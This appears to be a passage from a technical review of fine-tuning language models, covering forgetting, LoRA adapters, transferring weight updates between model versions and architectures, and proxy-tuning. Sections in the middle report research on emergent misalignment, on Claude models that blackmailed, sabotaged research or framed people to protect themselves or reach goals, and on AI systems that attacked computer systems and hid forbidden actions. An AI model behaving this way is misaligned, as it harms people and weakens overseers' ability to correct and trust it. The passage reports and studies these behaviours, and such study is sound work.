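Supervised tuning was about as good as SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. Either method could cause heavy forgetting if its settings were badly chosen. For chemistry, choosing the supervised settings only for performance on the new task raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points but lowered performance on other tasks by a further 7.1 points.

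These results weaken the claim that supervised tuning must cause forgetting, but they don't refute the explanation based on distance, because a lower learning rate may help by keeping the model close to its starting point. They don't fully explain Shenfeld's original result either, since that study also compared many settings for each method. The two teams used models of different sizes, and Joshi and colleagues compared supervised tuning mainly with SDFT rather than with reinforcement learning.

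Most of the loss was on tests that required the model to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or an answer in a set format. Scores on multiple-choice tests changed much less. The model may still contain some of the knowledge that seems to have been lost, but be worse at using it in a full answer.

The same distance matters for a model's general usefulness. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models fine-tuned on school mathematics became less helpful as their KL divergence from the starting model grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 per token. Larger models lost less helpfulness. Tuning can also weaken earlier safety training.

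Preventing forgetting takes more work in testing than in training. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign in the training loss or in the size of the weight changes, so a developer has to test the older abilities directly. They reduced this work by using three of the nine groups of tests, which led to the same choice of settings as all nine. They also tried a search that started with small batches and lowered the learning rate whenever the model forgot too much. It needed 4 runs per task instead of 21, and found the best settings for two tasks and settings 2.7 points worse than the best for the bar exam.

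SDFT also takes at least 10N FLOPs per token, compared with 6N for supervised tuning, because the model has to write its own answers and the copy has to read them. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute, for models that learn several tasks in a row. Developers often mix some old examples into the new training data. The method replaces those examples with the model's own answers and leaves the training procedure unchanged.

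### LoRA usually forgets less, but not always

A LoRA adapter limits how a model can change, which often protects its other abilities. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small, older language model, on a series of text-classification tasks. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. But LoRA also learned less, and its final accuracy over all the tasks was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

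LoRA can also reduce forgetting during reinforcement learning. Verma used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics. After full fine-tuning, its score on a test of long written reasoning fell from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA version scored 0.467. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always prevent forgetting, although this was one small set of experiments and the LoRA run also used a base model stored in fewer bits.

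Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA with five other adapter methods, choosing a learning rate for each. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while remaining competitive on the new tasks. Restoring the strongest parts of the original weight matrices after tuning recovered more of the models' old behaviour than restoring weaker parts. This fits the finding from weight editing that a model depends heavily on its matrices' dominant directions.

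The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced an earlier result that LoRA learns less and forgets less, but only at the learning rate that was best for the new task. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning also forgot less, and some version of it beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Using the same update rule as in pretraining gave the best results.

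LoRA sometimes does worse than full fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) taught a model official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on unrelated tests by 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the amount of training data. LoRA caused more forgetting and taught the guidelines less well. With LoRA, the model's score for following instructions fell by 11 to 14 points. The paper suggests that intruder dimensions, the strong new directions that LoRA can add to weight matrices, may be responsible.

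LoRA is a reasonable first choice for a developer who can do only a few training runs, but full fine-tuning may work as well or better if they can test several learning rates.

### Insecure code led to harmful answers elsewhere

Tuning can also produce behaviour that nobody trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. They asked the tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

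The hostility seems to have come from training on examples in which the assistant acted against the user's interests, not from insecure code alone. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, a model trained on the same code did not become hostile.

OpenAI researchers later found directions in the hidden states of such models that they describe as a "misaligned persona". Steering a model towards the most important of these directions made its answers worse, and steering it away suppressed the harmful behaviour. Some reasoning models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy persona". If insecure code and hostile answers both depend on such a persona, a training step that strengthens it will make both more likely. In the gradient example, this would mean that the gradients of the two tasks have a positive dot product, even though the tasks look unrelated to a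 person.

OpenAI's researchers reversed the damage with a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to the original bad examples. But someone has to notice the damage first, and tests of coding ability would not reveal it.

Good behaviour might spread in the same way. Qureshi calls this possibility "emergent alignment" in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors.

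### Ethical advice changed the model's own conduct

Anthropic's work on its Claude models gives the clearest example of tuning for one task improving behaviour on others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which an AI system could protect itself or reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three of these tests.

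They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This used 30 million tokens but lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but explained why more often in the new set. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

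The researchers also trained the model on ordinary conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. In the tests, the model instead had to act on its own with software tools. Training on 3 million tokens of advice gave the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of test-like examples.

The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude wrote a first answer, then revised it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as before training.

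Kutasov and colleagues then used a separate automated audit with a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice misbehaved least overall. Training on test-like examples reduced misbehaviour in the original tests but not in the audit, so this kind of training can make a problem harder to detect without solving it. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like situations. It almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

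In a much smaller study, Alderete and colleagues also found that explanations helped. Training a classifier to write a one-sentence reason after judging a prompt safe or unsafe raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length had no effect. But on adversarial prompts unlike the training data, their tuned classifiers were 8 to 23 points less accurate than an untuned model given only instructions. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the untuned model. The untuned model was 20 times larger, which may explain part of the difference.

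Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Training on documents about badly behaved AI changed a model's behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic conversations and tasks with tools, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. The companies used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain the different results.

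How fine-tuning generalises can also depend on what a model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples. The models could still end up with different values.

### What it costs to cover new situations

If training on advice works as well in other cases as it did for Kutasov and colleagues, one small dataset could improve a model's conduct in many situations. For the 8-billion-weight model used in the earlier estimates, training on 3 million tokens would take about 6 minutes on one accelerator, and even 85 million would take less than 3 hours. Most of the expense would come from writing and revising the examples and testing the result. But the team tested only a limited range of situations, mostly on two sizes of Claude model, and can't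 rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

Their colleague Jack Lindsey is less optimistic about alignment training in general. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that broad improvement is possible but not that it is usual. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. If training carries over poorly, a developer has to find the contexts where it fails, investigate the cause and tune the model again. This work grows with the number of situations, and OpenAI researchers note that training for each one becomes harder as people use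 AI in more ways.

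## Can a weight change be reused on a later version of the same model?

A developer can often add an old weight change to the next version of a model and keep most of the tuned behaviour, as long as the two versions' weights are close. If the weights are too far apart, adding the change does nothing useful or makes the new model worse. In image models, the best method so far for adapting the old change recovers a little over half of what fresh tuning would gain. Even a poorly matched change can be a useful starting point for a new round of tuning.

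### Why an old update can reach the wrong unit

A weight change works on another model only if the weight in each position it alters has the same role there. Training does not predetermine which hidden unit (one of the numbers a layer computes between input and output) has which role.

Model A is a network with one input x and two hidden units. Unit 1 computes x and unit 2 computes −x, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's output is 2 times unit 1 plus 5 times unit 2, so an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of −1 gives 5. Model B is the same network with the two units swapped, so its first unit computes −x and has an output weight of 5. A and B give the same output for every input.

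Suppose someone fine-tunes A to answer 3 instead of 2 when the input is 1. Training raises the first output weight from 2 to 3, so the update is +1 on that weight. In B, the first output weight belongs to the unit that handles negative inputs:

| | Answer to 1 | Answer to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A or model B | 2 | 5 |
| A with the update | 3 | 5 |
| B with the same update | 2 | 6 |
| B with the update moved to the second output weight | 3 | 5 |

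The same swap is possible in any layer that treats its units separately. If a matrix P reorders the units, the layer's weights W and bias b become PW and Pb, the next layer's matrix V becomes VPᵀ to match the new order, and the network still computes the same function. A feed-forward layer in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 hidden units, which can be ordered in more than 10^53,000 ways. Two models that start from different random weights will almost certainly have different orders after training.

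If the later version was made by training the old model further, its units usually stay in the same order, because each training step changes the weights only slightly. The old update then still applies to the right units, though it may no longer have the intended effect if the weights around them have changed a lot.

### Models joined by a straight line

Researchers can test whether two models are close in the relevant sense by mixing their weights:

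θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_A + t · θ_B

As t goes from 0 to 1, this formula traces the straight line from one model to the other. The two models are linearly connected if every model on that line also performs well.

Models A and B fail this test even though they compute the same function. In the model halfway between them, the first and second units both have an input weight of zero, the average of 1 and −1, so the model outputs 0 for every input.

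If two models are linearly connected, weights in the same position probably have similar functions, so an update made for one model is more likely to work on the other. It may still fail, because the test for linear connectivity is run on the two models without the update.

### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried the simplest possible transfer. They subtracted the base weights of Meta's Llama 3.0, in the version with 8 billion weights, from those of Meta's tuned version, Llama 3.0 Instruct. They then added this diff vector to the base weights of Llama 3.1, without any training, and also tried the reverse:

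| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + update from 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 base + update from 3.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, so of these tests it comes closest to measuring control over behaviour. With the old update, Llama 3.1 scored 83.3 on IFEval, higher than the 80.5 of Meta's own tuned version. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored only 29.9, while Meta's version scored 50.3.

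The low MATH score is close to the 28.8 scored by Llama 3.0 Instruct, the model the update came from, so the update gave Llama 3.1 about as much mathematical skill as it had given Llama 3.0. Meta's later tuning was better at mathematics, and most of that improvement was transferable too. Adding the newer update to the older base raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7. A company that reuses an old update should therefore expect the update's old behaviour on the new base, without any later improvements in tuning methods.

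The method also works on a larger model. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) made the same transfer between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, and the resulting model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average performance.

Updates from reinforcement learning can also carry over. Researchers made Tülu 3.1, an open model, by tuning Llama 3.1 in several stages, the last with GRPO. When Lin and colleagues added the whole update to the Llama 3.0 base, the GSM8K score rose from 55.6 to 85.8, compared with 89.9 for Tülu 3.1 itself.

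A developer who has tuned a model for one language has a more typical reason to reuse an update. Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, and added each update to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested the results on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages:

| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
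| Llama 3.0 Instruct, tuned on the language | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + old update | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

The update helped in Malagasy and Turkish. In Sinhala, the new model was already better than the old tuned one, and the update slightly lowered its score. The study did not tune Llama 3.1 directly on these languages, so the table doesn't show how much better a new training run would have been. None of the tests measured refusals or other safety behaviour, so a developer would have to check these separately after a transfer.

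### Transfers within one training run

To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its pretraining had a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage on better data, including more science and mathematics. The researchers tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting weight change to the other four checkpoints.

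The table gives the scores on GSM8K. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 are from steps 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 of the first stage, and checkpoints 4 and 5 are from steps 6,000 and 12,000 of the second.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Update from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
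| Update from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Update from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Update from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Update from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The update from checkpoint 4 raised checkpoint 5's score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 it reached when tuned directly. But the update from checkpoint 1 cut checkpoint 4's score from 64.5 to 27.5. Both updates came from training on the same examples, so a developer can't tell from the examples alone whether an update is safe to reuse.

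Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together in a linearly connected region. They infer this from the pattern of scores, without testing models interpolated linearly between checkpoints. They also conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred update. But their two strongest checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart, while the first three are about 300,000 steps apart, so the experiment can't separate the effect of strength from that of closeness.

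The update from checkpoint 3 raised checkpoint 4 by 4 points, but the update from checkpoint 4 did not improve checkpoint 3. The distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, so closeness can't fully explain whether an update transfers. A likely reason for the difference is that an update contains only what the training had to add. Checkpoint 4 could already solve most of the problems, so its update may have refined skills that checkpoint 3 did not yet have.

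The dot product that helps explain forgetting also helps explain the harmful transfers. Tuning computed the update τ from the gradients of the old base. As further pretraining moves the weights, the task's gradient g changes, and g · τ can become positive, so that the update raises the loss it once lowered. A large update can also overshoot, even if it starts in the right direction.

### The old update as a head start

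A developer who still has the training examples can add the old update to the new base and then fine-tune the result. Lin and colleagues tried this on all 20 pairs of checkpoints, and on GSM8K it always scored higher than fine-tuning the new checkpoint directly and reached a good score in fewer steps. Even the worst transfers recovered after fine-tuning. For example, checkpoint 5 scored 19.6 with the update from checkpoint 1 and 78.6 after fine-tuning, compared with 75.5 for direct fine-tuning.

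Part of this advantage probably comes from extra training. Each tuning run used 30,000 steps of 8 examples, or slightly more than one pass through the data. A model with a transferred update has in effect had two rounds of training on the same examples, while the directly tuned model has had one. Lin and colleagues don't compare it with a model tuned directly for two rounds. A company that has already done the first round, though, gets the extra training without any additional computing.

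The gains were less consistent on MATH500, a harder set, where 17 of the 20 pairs beat direct tuning. On three tests unlike the training data, one of the pairs did about as well as direct tuning, so the head start did not seem to make the model generalize worse.

A company can repeat the procedure with each release by carrying the latest update forward and tuning again. At checkpoint 3, this scored 67.0 on GSM8K, against 62.7 when only the update from checkpoint 2 was reused and 60.4 with no reuse. At the two later checkpoints, carrying updates forward scored about the same as reusing only the latest one.

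### Matching units before transfer

If the units of two models are in different orders, a developer can try to match the units before adding the update. This is called re-basin, because the goal is to move one model into the same low-loss region, or basin, as the other. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransFusion, a version for transformers, the type of network used in language models.

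The software looks for the order of the old model's units that makes its weights most similar to the new model's. Finding the best order for all layers at once is too hard, so the software solves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the order stops changing in every layer. It then reorders the update in the same way and adds it to the new model. This needs no training data, and the same reordering works for every update made for the old model.

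The units in an attention layer belong to separate groups called heads. Earlier methods could mix units from different heads, which changes what the network computes. TransFusion first pairs whole heads and then matches the units within each pair. It pairs heads by the singular values of their weight matrices, which stay the same however the units are ordered.

Rinaldi and colleagues tested TransFusion on image classifiers with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On a set of house-number photographs, adding the weight change directly lowered accuracy by 22 points, while TransFusion raised it by 3.6 points. TransFusion's largest gain on the four image tasks was 5 points, on satellite photographs, where the untuned model scored 49% and the tuned source model scored above 95%. TransFusion therefore prevented most of the harm from direct addition but transferred little of the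 source model's skill.

One reason may be that the new model spreads the function of one old unit over several new ones, rather than keeping the same units in another order. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, allow for this by rotating the update instead of reordering it. Each training step changes a matrix by a multiple of g·xᵀ, where g is the output gradient and x is the input, so an update is a sum of such products. Their method, BiCo, runs a few examples through both models to find one rotation that turns the old model's inputs into the new model's, and another that does the same for the gradients. It then applies both to the update. Swapping two units is a special case of such a rotation.

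*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces another repair, GradFix, which edits the update without moving any of its numbers. It estimates the gradient of the new model's loss from a few labelled examples, then deletes every number in the update whose sign is not opposite to the gradient's, because adding those numbers would not lower the loss. If the update is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−1, −2, 0.5), multiplying each number by its gradient gives estimated changes in the loss of −0.3, 0.4 and 0.05. Adding the whole update would therefore raise the loss by about 0.15, while adding only the first number would lower it by about 0.3.

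Son and colleagues compared the repairs on eight image tasks, again with two models of the same architecture. GradFix and BiCo used five examples per class.

| Method | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Update added directly | −8.0 |
| TransFusion | +1.6 |
| GradFix | +8.6 |
| BiCo | +17.8 |
| New model fully fine-tuned | +30.7 |

BiCo achieved 58% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Some of this may come from the new examples, which both BiCo and GradFix use. In the GradFix paper's tests on five image tasks, with five examples per class, GradFix averaged 67.6%, while an equally short training run on those examples alone reached 65.0%, so the old update added only 2.6 points.

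The results for text models are also modest. GradFix transferred updates from T5, an older text model, to FLAN-T5, a version trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5 averaged 43.5% on five classification tasks without an update, 42.1% with direct addition, 58.5% with GradFix and 89.4% after full fine-tuning. The good results from direct addition between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 suggest that their units already matched. Developers don't need these repairs when the units match, and otherwise they will usually get a better result from retraining.

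### Reusing adapters when the base changes

A company with many LoRA adapters has to update all of them when it changes the base model. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 adapters that each take four hours to train on one chip. Retraining them for each new version of the base would take 8,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Their method starts each new adapter from a mixture of two earlier changes:

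start = α · (change in the base model) + β · (old adapter)

The software first compresses the change between the old and new base models to the size of an adapter. It then tries 20 combinations of α, which scales this compressed change, and β, which scales the old adapter, on 512 examples and keeps the best. The chosen β was between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter worked best when strengthened. The chosen α was between 0.1 and 0.7. A positive α is a little surprising, because the new base model already contains the change and α adds more of it.

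Ordinary LoRA training follows, with a penalty for moving the adapter away from its starting point. The penalty starts strong to keep the adapter near a good solution, then becomes ten times weaker so the adapter can improve further.

Xu and colleagues measured the total time for six tasks on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, including the search for α and β:

| Method | Hours | Average accuracy |
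|---|---|---|
| New adapter trained from scratch | 210 | 88.8% |
| Old adapter copied, then tuned | 111 | 89.2% |
| ReLoRA | 91 | 89.9% |

ReLoRA was 2.3 times as fast as training from scratch. Copying the old adapter and tuning it saved 83% as much time, so a small company could get most of the benefit without new software.

The paper also reports that ReLoRA reached a target accuracy 8.9 times as fast as training from scratch on one task. This figure is doubtful, because the paper gives 71 hours for training from scratch to that target, but its table of total times gives only 47 hours for the whole process on the same task.

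The new base models were also artificial. Xu and colleagues made each one by training the old base with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a public dataset. Such a change keeps the units in order and is easy to compress. A real release can change every weight freely, so it may be harder to adapt to.

### Apple's adapters lasted one generation

Apple provides a programming framework that lets app developers train LoRA adapters for its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters (Apple, 2025). Apple's experience shows how often an update to the base model can make adapters obsolete.

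Each adapter for Apple's model works with only one version of the model. On the page for its training software, *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the software and to retrain when the operating system changes. An adapter takes about 160 megabytes, so Apple advises keeping the different versions on a server and having each user's device download the one that fits. Apple also advises developers to try prompts and outside tools before considering an adapter, because of the "steep requirements" for training and retraining.

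The computation for retraining was a small part of that burden. Apple suggests at least 5,000 examples for a complex task. If each example has 500 tokens and training makes five passes through them, LoRA on a 3-billion-weight model takes about 6 minutes at the speed assumed for the earlier estimates. The developer also has to keep the examples, test the new adapter for quality and safety, and distribute it while some users still have the old system.

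Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *Heirloom* that Apple's model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. They also found that an adapter can lose accuracy when copied to a new version, even if the architecture stays the same. After one such refresh of a Qwen model, a copied adapter was 7.2 points less accurate than before.

In June 2026, a developer asked in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* whether there would be training software for OS 27, the next generation of Apple's operating systems. Apple replied that it would no longer support adapters as of OS 27, and gave no reason. According to the current page for the training software, its last release does not work with OS 27 or later.

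An app developer who relied on an adapter therefore can't move it to OS 27 by retraining, however little compute that would take. OpenAI's customers depend on their supplier in a similar way, since their fine-tuned models are retired along with their base models. Someone who runs an open model can keep the old base for as long as they like and switch to a new one only after the tuned behaviour passes their tests.

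## Can a tuned behaviour be moved to a model with a different architecture?

A developer can usually move a tuned behaviour to a model with a different architecture by training the new model on either the original examples or the old model's answers. This works much better than converting the old adapter for the new architecture. Attempts at conversion have brought small gains at best, and one converted adapter made the new model perform worse than with no adapter. A developer can also leave the new model untrained and correct its token scores with a pair of small models, but these must then run for every answer.

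### Why the old adapter no longer fits

A new architecture may have no weights in the positions that an old update changes. In their Heirloom study, Chen and colleagues give the example of two small models from the Qwen series:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 24 |
| Layers with ordinary attention | 28 | 6 |
| Layers with linear attention | 0 | 18 |
| Vocabulary entries | 151,936 | 248,320 |

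Linear attention keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. Its layers don't have the same query, key and value matrices as ordinary attention. An adapter on every matrix of Qwen3-1.7B changes 112 attention matrices, four in each layer, but the new model has at most 24 matrices of the same kind.

The feed-forward matrices keep their shape, but their inputs have changed, and someone still has to decide which of the 28 old layers corresponds to which of the 24 new ones. If the two models also differ in width, even the feed-forward parts don't fit, because an adapter's matrix A has one column for each number in its input.

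The new vocabulary is 63% larger and uses different token numbers. An adapter can still load, but the developer can no longer compare the two models' token probabilities entry by entry.

Copying only the parts of an adapter that fit the new model has little effect. Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini have the same number of layers and the same width, but Phi-4-mini arranges its attention heads differently. When Chen and colleagues copied the matching parts of users' adapters from one model to the other, only 107 of 2,555 answers changed, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

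### Converting the weights

Weight-mapping methods try to express the old update in terms of the new model's matrices. They start from the components of each matrix with the largest singular values.

*LORA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) makes transfer easier by training an adapter that can only strengthen or weaken the strongest parts of the base model's matrices. Another model with similar parts can then use the adapter. The tests were mainly on image generators, and the method doesn't help anyone who already has an ordinary adapter.

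Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, convert ordinary adapters between language models, without any data or training. For each matrix, the software finds the strongest output directions U and input directions V in both the old model and the new one. It then looks for a matrix P that turns the old output directions into the new ones as closely as possible:

P = the matrix that minimises ‖P·U_old − U_new‖²

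The aligned directions are Ũ = P·U_old, and the software calculates Ṽ for the inputs in the same way. The converted update is

ΔW_new = Ũ · (Ũᵀ · ΔW_old · Ṽ) · Ṽᵀ

The part in brackets measures how much of the old update lies along each pair of aligned directions, and multiplying by the outer matrices turns those amounts back into an update. Suppose the software keeps only one output direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the old update would change the output by (1, 0). The converted update changes it by 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and the rest of the change is lost.

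The directions in U_old are at right angles to one another, so some P always fits perfectly, which makes Ũ equal to U_new. The formula therefore keeps the part of the old update that lies along the new model's strongest directions, even if those directions have different functions in the two models. The printed formula also works only when the two models have equal widths, because otherwise the matrix sizes don't match. The software skips any matrix without a counterpart of the same name, so on the Qwen upgrade it would probably drop most of the attention changes.

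Xia and colleagues converted adapters between four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights and scored them on four multiple-choice tests. The best result was on a set of hard school science questions, where a Gemma model's score rose from 71.4% to 75.2%. Training an adapter directly on that model gave 73.6%.

Most of the other gains were close to zero. The paper reports average relative gains of 0.85% for converted adapters and 0.98% for directly trained ones, but the 16 results in its main table average 0.67% and 1.32%, respectively. Two results on the hard science questions account for 80% of the converted adapters' total gain, and the other 14 average 0.15%. Direct training also improved many of these scores very little, so they often can't be used to measure how much of a skill the conversion preserved. Conversion failed where direct training clearly helped. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday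 reasoning, training an adapter for a Llama model gave a gain of 7.69%, while converting one gave 0.18%.

### A conversion that made the model worse

*LoRASuite* (2025) proposes another mapping, which matches layers and attention heads before a short round of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tried it on the Phi upgrade, using adapters that predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. The new model was right 26.3% of the time without an adapter and 8.9% of the time with the converted adapter, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing.

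They traced most of the loss to the published formula, which multiplies by the transpose of a weight matrix when it should use an inverse. In a layer with a single weight w, converting a change δ from a model to itself ought to return δ. The formula returns δ·w², which is nine times too large if w is 3. When they mapped one user's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini onto Phi-3.5-mini itself, accuracy fell by 25.8 points. On the real upgrade, the attention update in the first layer grew by an average factor of 610.

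The released software did not support these models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own from the paper's equations, and their result may be less favourable than one from the original software. But in LoRASuite's own tests, the converted adapter also scored within a point of the new model without an adapter before fine-tuning. On the Phi upgrade, the converted adapter reached 26.2% after fine-tuning on up to 100 labelled films, while a fresh adapter reached 47.6% with the same training.

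It may be better to match the signals inside two models than their weights. In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) run the same text through both models and record the inputs to each layer, X_old and X_new. They then find the matrix T that brings X_new·T closest to X_old, and apply T to the input side of the adapter. If every input in the new model were twice as large as its old counterpart, T would halve it before it reached the adapter. They used this method to move adapters from a Qwen2.5 text model to a model that also processes images. Performance improved on most tasks compared with training from a random start. However, the two models are closely related and have layers of the same shape, and the converted adapter was only a starting point for further training.

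### Adding a small model's change in scores

Models with completely different layers still produce the same kind of output, a score for each possible next token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, transfer the effect of tuning at this point. They take a small model in a tuned and an untuned version, and add the difference between their scores to the scores of a large untuned model:

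p = softmax(s_large + s_small,tuned − s_small,untuned)

Softmax is the step that converts scores into probabilities. Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" are the only possible next tokens after a dangerous request:

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 3 | 1 |
| Small model, tuned | 0 | 4 |
| Small model, untuned | 2 | 1 |
| Combined score | 1 | 4 |

The probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.12 to 0.95, although the large model is unchanged. A developer can weaken or strengthen the effect by multiplying the difference by a constant, much as with a steering vector.

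Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights to control the one with 70 billion:

| Model | Preferred answers to instructions | School mathematics | Toxic outputs | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, tuned | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| Large, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| Large, with proxy-tuning | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| Large, tuned directly | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% |

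In "Tuning Language Models by Proxy", proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and Meta's tuned version. It transferred behaviour better than skill. Proxy-tuning removed toxic outputs entirely and almost matched direct tuning at following instructions, but it closed only about half of the gap in mathematics. In programming, the large model solved 70.7% of problems with a proxy trained on code, barely more than the 68.9% that the proxy solved alone. The directly tuned large model solved 89.2%.

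Proxy-tuning needs little training but adds computation for every token the system processes afterwards. Running a 70-billion-weight model with two 7-billion-weight proxies takes 20% more arithmetic than running it alone. With a 13-billion-weight model, the same proxies more than double the arithmetic. Training a LoRA adapter on 10 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ more FLOPs for the 70-billion-weight model than for a proxy. Running the proxies cancels that saving after about 90 million tokens, or 180,000 answers of 500 tokens. Proxy-tuning therefore suits light use, or a model whose weights the developer can't change.

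Even then, the owner has to reveal the model's token scores. OpenAI revealed only the top five for GPT-3.5, so Liu and colleagues had to limit their test to multiple-choice questions. A proxy trained on recent news raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

The formula also requires a shared vocabulary, since it adds scores token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Two OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights each could then serve as proxies for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, a model from a different family. The combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

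### Training the new model on the old one's answers

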